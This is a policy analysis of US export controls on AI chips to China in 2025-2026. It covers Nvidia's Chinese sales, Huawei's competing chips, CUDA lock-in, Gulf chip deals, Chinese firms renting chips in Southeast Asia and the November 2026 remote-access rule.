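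Nvidia grew very quickly without China. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, and the licensed Chinese sales were about 2 per cent of that. This weakens the claim that American firms need Chinese revenue to pay for better chips. Nvidia's operating expenses for the quarter, including research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. Chinese revenue could matter more to a smaller company, or to Nvidia if demand for AI chips elsewhere fell.

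Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. AsiaOne also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list prices the order would be worth over $35 billion, more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. The cards may not be delivered, because Beijing has blocked Nvidia products that Washington permitted before. But if Beijing lets them in, these cards, which need no US license, may do more than the H200 to keep Chinese firms on Nvidia's technology.

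### Protection, security or bargaining

American officials mostly explain Beijing's refusal to buy as protection for Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that Beijing was holding companies back to keep their investment in the domestic industry. After visiting Beijing in May, Trump said that China wanted to develop its own chips. Jamieson Greer, the United States Trade Representative, said the purchases were a sovereign decision for China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, agrees with Lutnick and Trump. Technopolis News reports his view that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

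Chinese regulators have emphasised security, and they have some grounds for concern even if the H20 has no backdoor. Washington can stop supplying chips, spare parts and software updates whenever it likes, as it showed with the H20. Every licensed H200 shipment also stops in the United States for testing before reaching China, which gives them another reason for suspicion. But security alone does not explain why Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent train models on H200s while steering them to Chinese chips for inference, since a hidden switch would be just as dangerous in a training cluster.

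Beijing may also have refused in order to get a better offer. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in the summer of 2025, and in December Trump offered the H200, which is almost seven times as fast. Chinese negotiators also wanted Washington to relax its controls on HBM, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025. HBM would help Huawei make more chips, so the request fits a government that wants its own chip industry more than it wants Nvidia's chips. Beijing's response to the H200 also fits this, because a buyer holding out for a better product would normally buy plenty of it, and Beijing admitted only a small share of what Washington allowed.

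Beijing's desire to protect Chinese chipmakers best explains the pattern, with security a sincere but secondary concern. Because Beijing decides what Chinese companies may import, it has been able to let in foreign chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies would mostly choose Nvidia over Huawei, but their government does not let them choose freely. The dependence argument assumes that they can.

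### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). He again put the share at zero in a 2026 interview quoted in Tech Newsday's *Nvidia says its China AI chip market share has dropped to zero* (2026), and added that "conceding an entire market the size of China" made little strategic sense. He later said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*.

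The market research firm IDC reached a very different figure, giving Nvidia 55 per cent of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Huawei shipped about 812,000, or a fifth of the total. The chip units of Alibaba and Baidu shipped 265,000 and about 116,000 respectively, and Cambricon also shipped about 116,000.

Huang was talking about current sales of Nvidia's main data-centre chips, while IDC counted cards of many kinds over a whole year. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales would account for fewer than 400,000 cards at about $12,000 each, so most of the 2.2 million that IDC attributes to Nvidia were probably cheaper cards, or chips that distributors already held. Nvidia still supplied many cards to Chinese data centres, but it lost most of its sales of powerful chips there.

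Chinese suppliers grew quickly during this period. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than forty times its revenue a year earlier. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice IDC's count of its 2025 shipments. Somala and Bye may count chips and cards differently from IDC, so the growth rate is uncertain.

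The Chinese regulators who compared domestic chips with Nvidia's in 2025 were right about processing power. Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,000, five times that of Nvidia's H20. But they misjudged supply. By August 2026, the 910C had sold out and officials were letting companies buy Nvidia's H200s.

Memory is the weakest part of Huawei's newer chips. In September 2025 the company announced the Ascend 950PR, which uses memory Huawei designed itself, with a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second, a third of the H200's. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example would pass through the chip's processors about 23 times a second, compared with 57 for an H20 and 69 for an H200. Huawei designed the 950PR for work that depends less on memory, such as processing a user's prompt before the answer begins. The company planned a second version, with a memory bandwidth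 of 4,000 gigabytes a second, for the end of 2026.

The quantity of memory matters as well as its speed. Chinese firms stockpiled Korean high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and they now need Chinese manufacturers to replace it. Until those manufacturers succeed, memory will limit Huawei's output more than lithography machines do.

### Did American controls create the Chinese industry?

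Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before Washington restricted AI chips. In 2014, the year it created the Big Fund, the government published guidelines calling for the industry to reach the world's leading level by 2030. A year later, planners working on the "Made in China 2025" programme aimed for China to meet 70 per cent of its own needs for core components and materials by 2025. The Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the October 2022 controls.

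But these plans and companies did not win many customers. China missed its chip targets by a wide margin, and its AI developers kept buying Nvidia's products because they were better. When Washington cut off Nvidia's best chips, those developers had a reason to test Huawei's hardware, report its faults and pay for improvements. The state had built much of the supply, but much of the demand came from American controls, so Huang's claim that controls strengthened Huawei is convincing on this point.

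Lifting the controls now would not necessarily weaken Huawei, because Beijing has restricted imports since the summer of 2025 to protect Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia. Even if Washington licensed every H200 that Chinese firms wanted, Huawei would still have state-funded data centres and most inference work reserved for it.

Huang could answer that Beijing became so protective because Washington cut Huawei off in 2019 and has tightened chip controls several times since 2022. That is probably part of the explanation, but the 2014 guidelines suggest Beijing would have moved in this direction anyway, perhaps more slowly and with more tolerance for foreign suppliers.

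### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

Even where Beijing limits purchases, Nvidia might keep its influence through CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to write programs for Nvidia's chips. CUDA includes a programming language, tools for finding errors and libraries of ready-made routines.

Most AI developers do not write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which is free and works with many kinds of chip. When the model has to multiply two large grids of numbers on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes the task to a routine in one of Nvidia's libraries, which engineers have tuned to the chip's processors and memory. If the model runs on thousands of chips, another Nvidia library moves the partial results between them.

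Huawei has to provide an equivalent for each of these routines. Its system, CANN, can connect to PyTorch, so a developer may be able to move a model without changing much of its code. But if a routine is missing, slow or faulty on Huawei's chips, the developer's engineers have to write a replacement or wait for Huawei to fix it, and they have fewer online guides and experienced colleagues to help them.

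This problem is much worse in training than in inference. A company that serves a finished model uses a fairly small set of routines, so engineers can tune those once and benefit for months. Researchers developing a new model keep trying new designs, which need new routines. Training also runs across thousands of chips for weeks, and one fault can stop the whole job.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed to complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. But Huawei has trained a large language model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, so training on Chinese hardware is possible, at least for the company that designed the chips and wrote the software.

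Beijing's July 2026 guidance follows the same division, with H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. Officials seem to know that Chinese developers depend on CUDA for training, and are limiting Nvidia to that work. Demand for inference grows with the number of users, so Huawei gets the part of the market likely to grow most, along with income to improve its training software.

Switching is also cheaper for large buyers, relative to what they spend on chips. Suppose a company needs 100 engineers for a year, at $150,000 each, to move its software to Huawei's chips. That $15 million is about 4 per cent of the bill for a company buying 10,000 H200s at $38,000 each, but twice the bill for a start-up buying 200. The engineering figures are invented, but large buyers do face a proportionally smaller cost, so CUDA does least to keep companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which Washington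 has licensed to buy H200s, from switching. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code, which should lower the cost for smaller companies by letting them share fixes.

Chinese developers can also keep using CUDA without licensed sales. They did so while Washington refused to license powerful chips, using older Nvidia chips, smuggled ones and ones rented abroad. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Moonshot's Bid to Rent 8,000+ Nvidia Blackwell GPUs via Europe* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, held talks about renting more than 8,000 Blackwell chips from European cloud companies. Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference, where switching away from CUDA is easier, so its interest probably reflects a shortage of computing power more than software habits.

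CUDA slows the move to Chinese chips, particularly in training. It is much harder to show that selling H200s strengthens that effect enough to justify the computing power China gains.

### Selling chips while refusing the machines

Supporters of chip sales can reply that controls on chipmaking equipment will keep China dependent whatever Beijing prefers, because Chinese customers will still need Nvidia as long as Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips. On this view, it is consistent to sell China chips while refusing to sell it the machines that make them.

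The most important chipmaking machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light with a 13.5-nanometre wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them. China's older machines use 193-nanometre light, which is too coarse to print the finest patterns in one pass. SMIC therefore makes Huawei's Ascend chips by splitting each pattern into several simpler ones and printing them in turn. Each pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the last, so the factory makes fewer wafers and more of the chips on them are faulty.

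The controls on the older machines have several gaps. Many of the rules depend on which factory will receive the equipment, so a supplier can often sell a machine to a factory that makes ordinary chips but not to one that makes advanced chips. Officials have to check that the buyer does not move the machine, convert the factory or send wafers to a restricted plant nearby.

The United States also needs its allies to apply similar rules. The Netherlands and Japan control exports of advanced equipment, but their rules rely more on lists of machines and less on the customer's identity than US rules do. They have also left their companies freer to repair machines China already owns. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so restricting servicing would gradually reduce the output of factories China has already equipped. Chinese toolmakers can also buy foreign components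 and use them to build machines that compete with the restricted ones.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024 from the world's five largest suppliers. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022, the year the controls began. Some of the machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and some of the buying was stockpiling ahead of new rules. Even so, buying this much equipment means China is still building up its chip industry.

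The policy is also weak on memory. As of September 2025, BIS had not put Changxin, China's leading hope for HBM, on the Entity List, so American suppliers could sell it more equipment than they could sell to a listed company such as SMIC. Washington was keeping foreign HBM out of China while letting American suppliers equip a Chinese company that might make a substitute.

Washington could close some of these gaps through better enforcement, but the policy would still have a problem. While equipment controls keep Chinese chips scarce, selling Tencent an H200 takes no order away from Huawei and only adds to China's compute. If the controls fail and Chinese chips become plentiful, the sale might take an order away from Huawei, but Beijing would have less reason to allow it.

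The policy therefore makes sense for a government that mainly wants leverage, because a threat to stop selling chips is stronger when China cannot make its own. It does not suit a government that wants Chinese developers to be short of compute, or one that expects chip sales to take customers away from Huawei. The leverage is also temporary. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. It also reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

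## Sales to partner countries and renting chips abroad

Selling AI chips to friendly countries while denying them to China works only if the chips serve the countries they are in, and often they do not. An engineer in Beijing can run a training job remotely in a Malaysian data centre as well as on chips in Shenzhen. Nvidia earns its normal price and Washington can count the data centre as a customer for American technology, but a Chinese company gets the compute.

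Selling chips to partner countries conflicts more with the goal of denying them to China than direct sales do, because third countries can buy Nvidia's best products. Washington has never licensed Blackwell chips for mainland China, but Chinese companies have rented tens of thousands of them in Southeast Asia. The Biden administration tried to ration chips by country. The Trump administration dropped that plan, negotiated with individual governments, and in November 2026 started to regulate who uses the chips.

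### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule divided countries into three groups, soon called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit on quantity |
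| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027 |
| 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

For a Tier 2 country, BIS would presume approval until exports reached the cap and refuse applications after that. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the cap, so the rule would hardly have affected a university or an ordinary business. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

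Companies could also earn larger allowances. A Tier 2 company that met the security standards of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could install about 320,000 H100s in a country over two years. A large cloud company from the United States or an allied country could get a single authorisation for data centres around the world. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI compute in Tier 1 and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country, and American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. The rule was meant to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries while letting everyone else buy enough chips for ordinary use. BIS also promised easier exports to users in places that raised no security concerns.

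Chip and cloud companies immediately criticized the rule. Nvidia said it would weaken American competitiveness, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on the administration to drop the quantity caps, which he thought would send customers to Chinese suppliers. The caps covered Switzerland, Poland and Portugal, whose governments did not consider their countries diversion risks.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the rule might help create what it was meant to prevent, a rival set of AI technologies centred on China. It also argued that supporters understated the harm to countries that had based their AI plans on American chips, such as Malaysia, which had been on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* raised the possibility that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would fill the gap, though this was a remote risk in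 early 2025, when SMIC could not meet demand inside China.

SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted a smaller effect on total sales. Operators planning large sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, or in India, Brazil or the Middle East would suffer, but the chips would go instead to Tier 1 countries or to the big American cloud companies building overseas. If so, the rule would mainly have shifted ownership of the world's AI data centres towards American firms. That makes complaints from companies like Microsoft odd, though Microsoft also wanted to build in Tier 2 countries without a ceiling.

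On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. It argued that the caps would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement but did not publish one, and for the next 18 months the old rule remained in the regulations, unenforced. Malaysia and Singapore, which had been due to face caps, again needed no licence for most purchases.

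### Chips for the Gulf

Trump was in Riyadh when BIS made its announcement. The same day, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand advanced chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwells. AMD announced a separate Saudi project worth up to $10 billion. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus with five gigawatts of power, enough for roughly 2.5 million Blackwell chips.

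Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the rest to American companies running data centres there. Cottier and Bye count one B300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e). If all 500,000 chips were B300s, they would equal about 1.25 million H100e a year, or 6 to 8 per cent of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country about 50,000 H100s over three years, not counting imports by specially authorised companies.

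The White House attached conditions. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with Washington's to prevent chips from being diverted. BIS also kept direct control over chip exports there, because the Gulf states, unlike Malaysia, had needed licences for advanced AI chips since 2023.

Shipments began slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed another 60,400 in September. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100e. Later in November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of the newest Blackwells each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those two licences covered up to about 175,000 H100e, less than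 a quarter of the 750,000 H200s that Washington was later reported to be willing to license for China.

David Sacks, who helped to negotiate the deals, argued that the Gulf states would build AI data centres with or without the United States, and that refusing to sell them chips would hand the business to Huawei. This argument is stronger for the Gulf than for China, because Gulf governments have money and energy, no chip industry to protect, and a real choice of supplier. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, so Washington had an example of a company that had changed sides. But in 2025 Huawei could not supply hundreds of thousands of good chips to anyone abroad, so Washington could have asked for more in return.

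One worry among critics was that chips could leak to China, directly or through Chinese customers. Sacks replied that a modern rack of Blackwells weighs about two tons and that an inspector can count the racks. Counting would reveal a missing rack, but not who was using the remaining ones.

The other worry was that the United States would move part of its AI lead abroad. Training frontier models in Abu Dhabi depends on a foreign government's electricity, police and goodwill. American companies were to own most of the compute, which lowers the risk, but Washington could still find it awkward to quarrel with the host government. The matching investment should help by adding capacity in the United States, provided that the Emirates would not have made it anyway.

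### The AI exports programme

The executive order of July 2025 on AI exports was meant to make this kind of deal routine. The early work was mostly administrative. In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched the programme by asking the public basic questions, including what a package should contain, how companies should form consortia and which federal support would help. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, officials added an initiative to include partner countries' own companies in the packages. Trump had announced the large Gulf agreements two months before he signed the order, so they did not come from the programme.

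According to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, Commerce Department officials were also considering in March 2026 whether countries that wanted more than 200,000 advanced chips should have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. That would have extended the Emirati terms to other countries. One part of the department would then have been subsidising sales abroad while another set these conditions for allowing them.

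### How a Chinese company rents chips it cannot buy

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in China. The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (March 2026) reported that the company was getting access to 36,000 Blackwell B200 chips, worth $2.5 billion, through Aolani Cloud, a Malaysian cloud provider. Nvidia and American regulators reportedly regarded the arrangement as lawful.

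Each step was legal for a different reason. BIS did not require a licence to ship the chips to Malaysia, because it was no longer enforcing the Diffusion Rule and Malaysia was not in any of the country groups that previously needed one. The buyer, Aolani, was not headquartered in China. ByteDance's engineers could then log in from wherever they worked, upload their data, run a training job and download the finished model without anyone exporting a chip to China.

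*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces BIS's view of remote computing to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was a service outside the export regulations. BIS confirmed the position in 2014. The distinction was sensible when companies rented servers to host websites, but it made less sense once they could rent the chips that the government was keeping out of China.

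Some rules did apply to chip rental. In May 2025, BIS warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer from an arms-embargoed country would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider renting chips to ByteDance for commercial models would not normally have such knowledge.

Measured by TPP, ByteDance's 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the 75,000 H200s that Washington would license a Chinese company to buy, and about the same as Huawei's Horinger data centre. It is also more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Malaysia through 2027 without special authorisations.

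Carnegie Endowment researchers concluded in May 2026 that both Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They thought Chinese companies were probably also renting chips in the United States, but on a smaller scale, because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on its own territory. BIS could already have attached conditions about cloud customers to its chip licences, and the researchers inferred that officials had not seen remote access as an imminent threat.

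A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, seems to have drawn American officials' attention to Chinese firms legally renting Nvidia chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the officials were mapping how these rentals worked. By 12 November, Chinese companies expected the US to close this gap in its rules. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Reuters account, based on three unnamed people, of companies asking data-centre operators to reserve capacity before the rules changed.

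### The guidance on overseas subsidiaries

Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwells outright abroad, through a gap that BIS seems to have created by accident. Since November 2023 an exporter had needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China, so sales to a Singaporean company owned by Tencent required one.

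For the most powerful chips, BIS moved this requirement in January 2025 into the paragraph containing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*). Four months later it told its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and exporters could then argue that the older restriction had lapsed too. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this "a HUGE problem" and thought that Chinese companies had very likely been buying the chips at scale (Freifeld, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*). Nobody has published a count, so his estimate of the scale is a guess.

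On 31 May 2026, a year after the decision that caused the confusion, BIS issued guidance saying that the requirement had remained in force throughout. *Enforcement pause has limits*, a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised exporters that they could no longer rely on a customer's address in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia.

The guidance was strict about future sales. An exporter can break the licence requirement without knowing that the buyer has a Chinese parent, because of the paragraph where the requirement now sits. But the guidance was lenient about past sales, and let data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence go on using and servicing them "until further notice". BIS would have found it hard to punish companies for relying on its own announcement, but the decision left an unknown number of Blackwells with Chinese subsidiaries.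 The guidance also did not restrict rental, so Tencent's subsidiary could still rent a Blackwell from a Malaysian company, though it could not buy one without a licence.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this provision a "logical extension" of the controls on Chinese-owned companies.

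"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. It takes 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed that, or 334 B200s, which is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, an economist's analysis of the effect on Southeast Asia, says that a threshold this low covers almost any AI data centre. The power figures support her, since servers holding 758 H200s would draw less than one megawatt before cooling, while AI data centres commonly draw tens or hundreds. Running continuously, those chips would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS once used to define a frontier model. So the threshold covers far more than frontier training, including companies that rent chips to run finished models for customers. BIS states in the rule that it meant to cover both uses.

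*Linked data centres.* An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several sites if those sites share resources, balance work between them and copy data to one another, because BIS adds them up. Suppose an operator in Johor has three such sites and rents 300 H200s to Chinese companies at each. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they provide about 14.2 million, so the operator's supplier needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

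The exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the prohibited use when it ships. Under American export law, an exporter also counts as knowing if it is aware that the use is highly probable or deliberately avoids finding out. A server company that ships 5,000 Blackwell chips to a new Malaysian firm and avoids asking who the firm's tenants are may therefore be liable. BIS expects exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. This standard is still looser than the one for sales to Chinese subsidiaries, where ignorance is no defence.

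The control still applies after a chip is delivered. If an operator buys chips for a Thai bank and later rents them to Alibaba above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change, even if it was not the original importer.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will rent them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. This requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore bring Blackwells to Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one. The exclusion does not cover chips for Chinese tenants, so Microsoft's supplier would need a licence if it knew Microsoft would rent 1,000 of the chips to ByteDance.

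Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal. An operator that rented to Chinese customers in good faith, relying on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, now needs permission from Washington, which suggests that the earlier rentals may have been illegal. Huxiu, a Chinese business publication, notes in *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026) that each violation can bring a fine of $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher, and that Washington can cut an offender off from American exports altogether.

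The rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its controls on model weights. It kept some provisions, notably the claim of authority over advanced chips made with American technology anywhere in the world.

The new rule overlaps with the Diffusion Rule more than the administration has suggested. Both make it harder for Malaysia to import chips than for Germany, and both favour American cloud companies operating abroad. The Diffusion Rule limited how many chips a country could have and did less to regulate the companies renting them. The new rule sets no national cap and targets those companies directly. This fits the aim of denying compute to China much better, because a chip that serves a Malaysian hospital gives ByteDance no computing power.

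### What Chinese companies can still do

The November rule has exceptions that Chinese companies may be able to use. The table lists the main ways to get access to Nvidia chips and the US requirements for each in early December 2026.

| How a Chinese company might get the compute | American licence? |
|---|---|
| Buys Blackwells for a data centre in mainland China | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
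| Buys H200s for a data centre in mainland China | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Buys Blackwells through a subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Rents Blackwells in Malaysia, above the threshold | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Rents Blackwells in Malaysia, below the threshold | None for the rental, though the operator may have needed one to import the chips |
| Rents chips abroad for a commercial recommendation system | None for the rental |
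| Rents chips in the United States | None |

BIS reviews rental above the threshold case by case, so under the written rules a Chinese company has a better chance of getting permission to use a Blackwell chip in Johor than to own one in Shenzhen. Officials may plan to refuse most rental applications anyway, but they could have closed the gap completely by writing a presumption of denial, as they did for purchases.

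The exemption for recommendation systems covers software that picks videos for social media users or products for shoppers. BIS says these uses do not pose the same threat. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommendation systems, so the exemption could matter a great deal to it. Chips that rank videos can also train language models, and an operator would have to look closely at a customer's work to tell the two uses apart.

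Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States because the rule covers only exports and transfers abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from overseas. This is defensible on oversight grounds, because American officials can inspect or disconnect a data centre in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor. It is harder to defend if the aim is to keep Chinese developers short of compute. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. According to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would change a position on cloud computing that has stood for nearly twenty years.

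### The first three weeks

The rule affected business before BIS had decided any licence application under it. Nanos and his co-authors cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, two American server makers, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

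Some of this will be temporary. Exporters tend to stop everything until their lawyers have read a new rule, and then resume part of it. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect can still arrive until 21 December. But rental prices have moved too. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 November that prices for Nvidia's strongest Blackwell were falling. The chief executive of Liquid Compute said that Asian data centres were trying to broker their compute "into the US". If they succeed, American AI companies will rent at a discount some of the compute that Chinese companies lost. This is about the best result a supporter of denial could hope for, and Nvidia would lose only future orders.

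Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and many of the projects depend on Chinese demand. Garcia Herrero describes Chinese companies as the dominant customers for rented chips in Southeast Asia, and Huxiu names ByteDance and Tencent among the tenants behind data-centre loans in the Asia-Pacific region. Repayment of a loan made against a long lease to ByteDance now depends on an American licence. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are reassessing projects that rely on Chinese customers.

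The affected governments have mostly tried to satisfy Washington. Huxiu reports that Indonesia promised to implement the rule, that Singapore was seeking trusted access to chips, and that Malaysia was considering a law to make operators disclose who they are and which chips they import. They had reason to cooperate, because the BIS rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. Singapore's position is especially awkward because Washington has also courted it for Pax Silica, a US coalition on chip and AI supply chains. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

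In Washington, the strongest support for the rule came from critics of chip sales. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said China had exploited such loopholes "for years". These critics could also fault the rule's timing, because Chinese companies trained their best models on rented chips while officials studied the problem, and existing contracts can run until February.

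SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run finished models overseas, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That is plausible because a training run needs thousands of closely linked chips in one place, which puts it above the rule's threshold. A company serving a finished model can divide its users between many small, unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, although it would pay more and have to manage many more contracts.

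If Chinese labs move training back to China, the January rule will matter more because they will need chips there that can train models. A company that loses 36,000 rented B200s and receives 75,000 H200s has slightly less processing power by TPP and uses more electricity, but it owns the chips. In February, when Congress was debating remote access and BIS had just eased H200 sales, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the two together as sending "mixed signals" about what Washington wanted.

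### Whose technology is spreading?

When BIS released the November rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting the adoption of American technology worldwide, as long as nobody used it to threaten national security. The rule makes that claim easier to test because it distinguishes the countries that host American chips from the companies that use them.

Before the rule, Malaysia looked like a success for the policy of exporting American AI. Its data centres were full of Nvidia chips, and Huawei had little of the market. But much of the demand came from Chinese companies, whose engineers wrote the software and trained the models. If Malaysian operators cannot replace those tenants, Malaysians themselves will turn out to have adopted less American AI technology than one would infer from the import figures. The rental market would then have been closer to an indirect sale to China,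 with Nvidia and data centre owners in Johor sharing the profits.

Supporters of the dependence argument can fairly say that this still had some value. ByteDance's engineers kept writing for Nvidia's chips, and Beijing could not block the arrangement at customs, the way it blocked the H20 and H200. Rental also gives Washington more leverage than a sale does, because an operator can end a tenant's access in minutes, while nobody can recall an H200 from Shenzhen. A government that wanted Chinese companies to depend on American technology, and to be able to withdraw it, would probably license rental more freely than sales. But in 2026 Washington loosened its rules on selling to China and then tightened its rules on renting. The chips on sale were older than the ones for rent, which explains part of the difference, but a rental rule could also have limited chip performance.

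The new rule also limits how American technology can spread in the five countries. American cloud companies can import chips freely, so governments there will find it easiest to get compute from American-owned data centres. That suits Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but it is less attractive to countries that want to control their own AI infrastructure, which the exports programme was meant to help them do. An Indonesian company taking part in a government-backed export package would need a licence for its chips unless its American partner owned the data centre.

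Huawei is the obvious alternative to Nvidia, but it has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad. For now, a Malaysian operator that cannot get a licence for Nvidia chips will probably sell its site, rent it to an American company or leave it half empty. CSIS's warning about a rival AI stack will matter more when Chinese factories make more chips than China needs. The region's governments will still remember then that in less than two years Washington planned to cap their chip imports, dropped the cap, and then required licences at a few days' notice.

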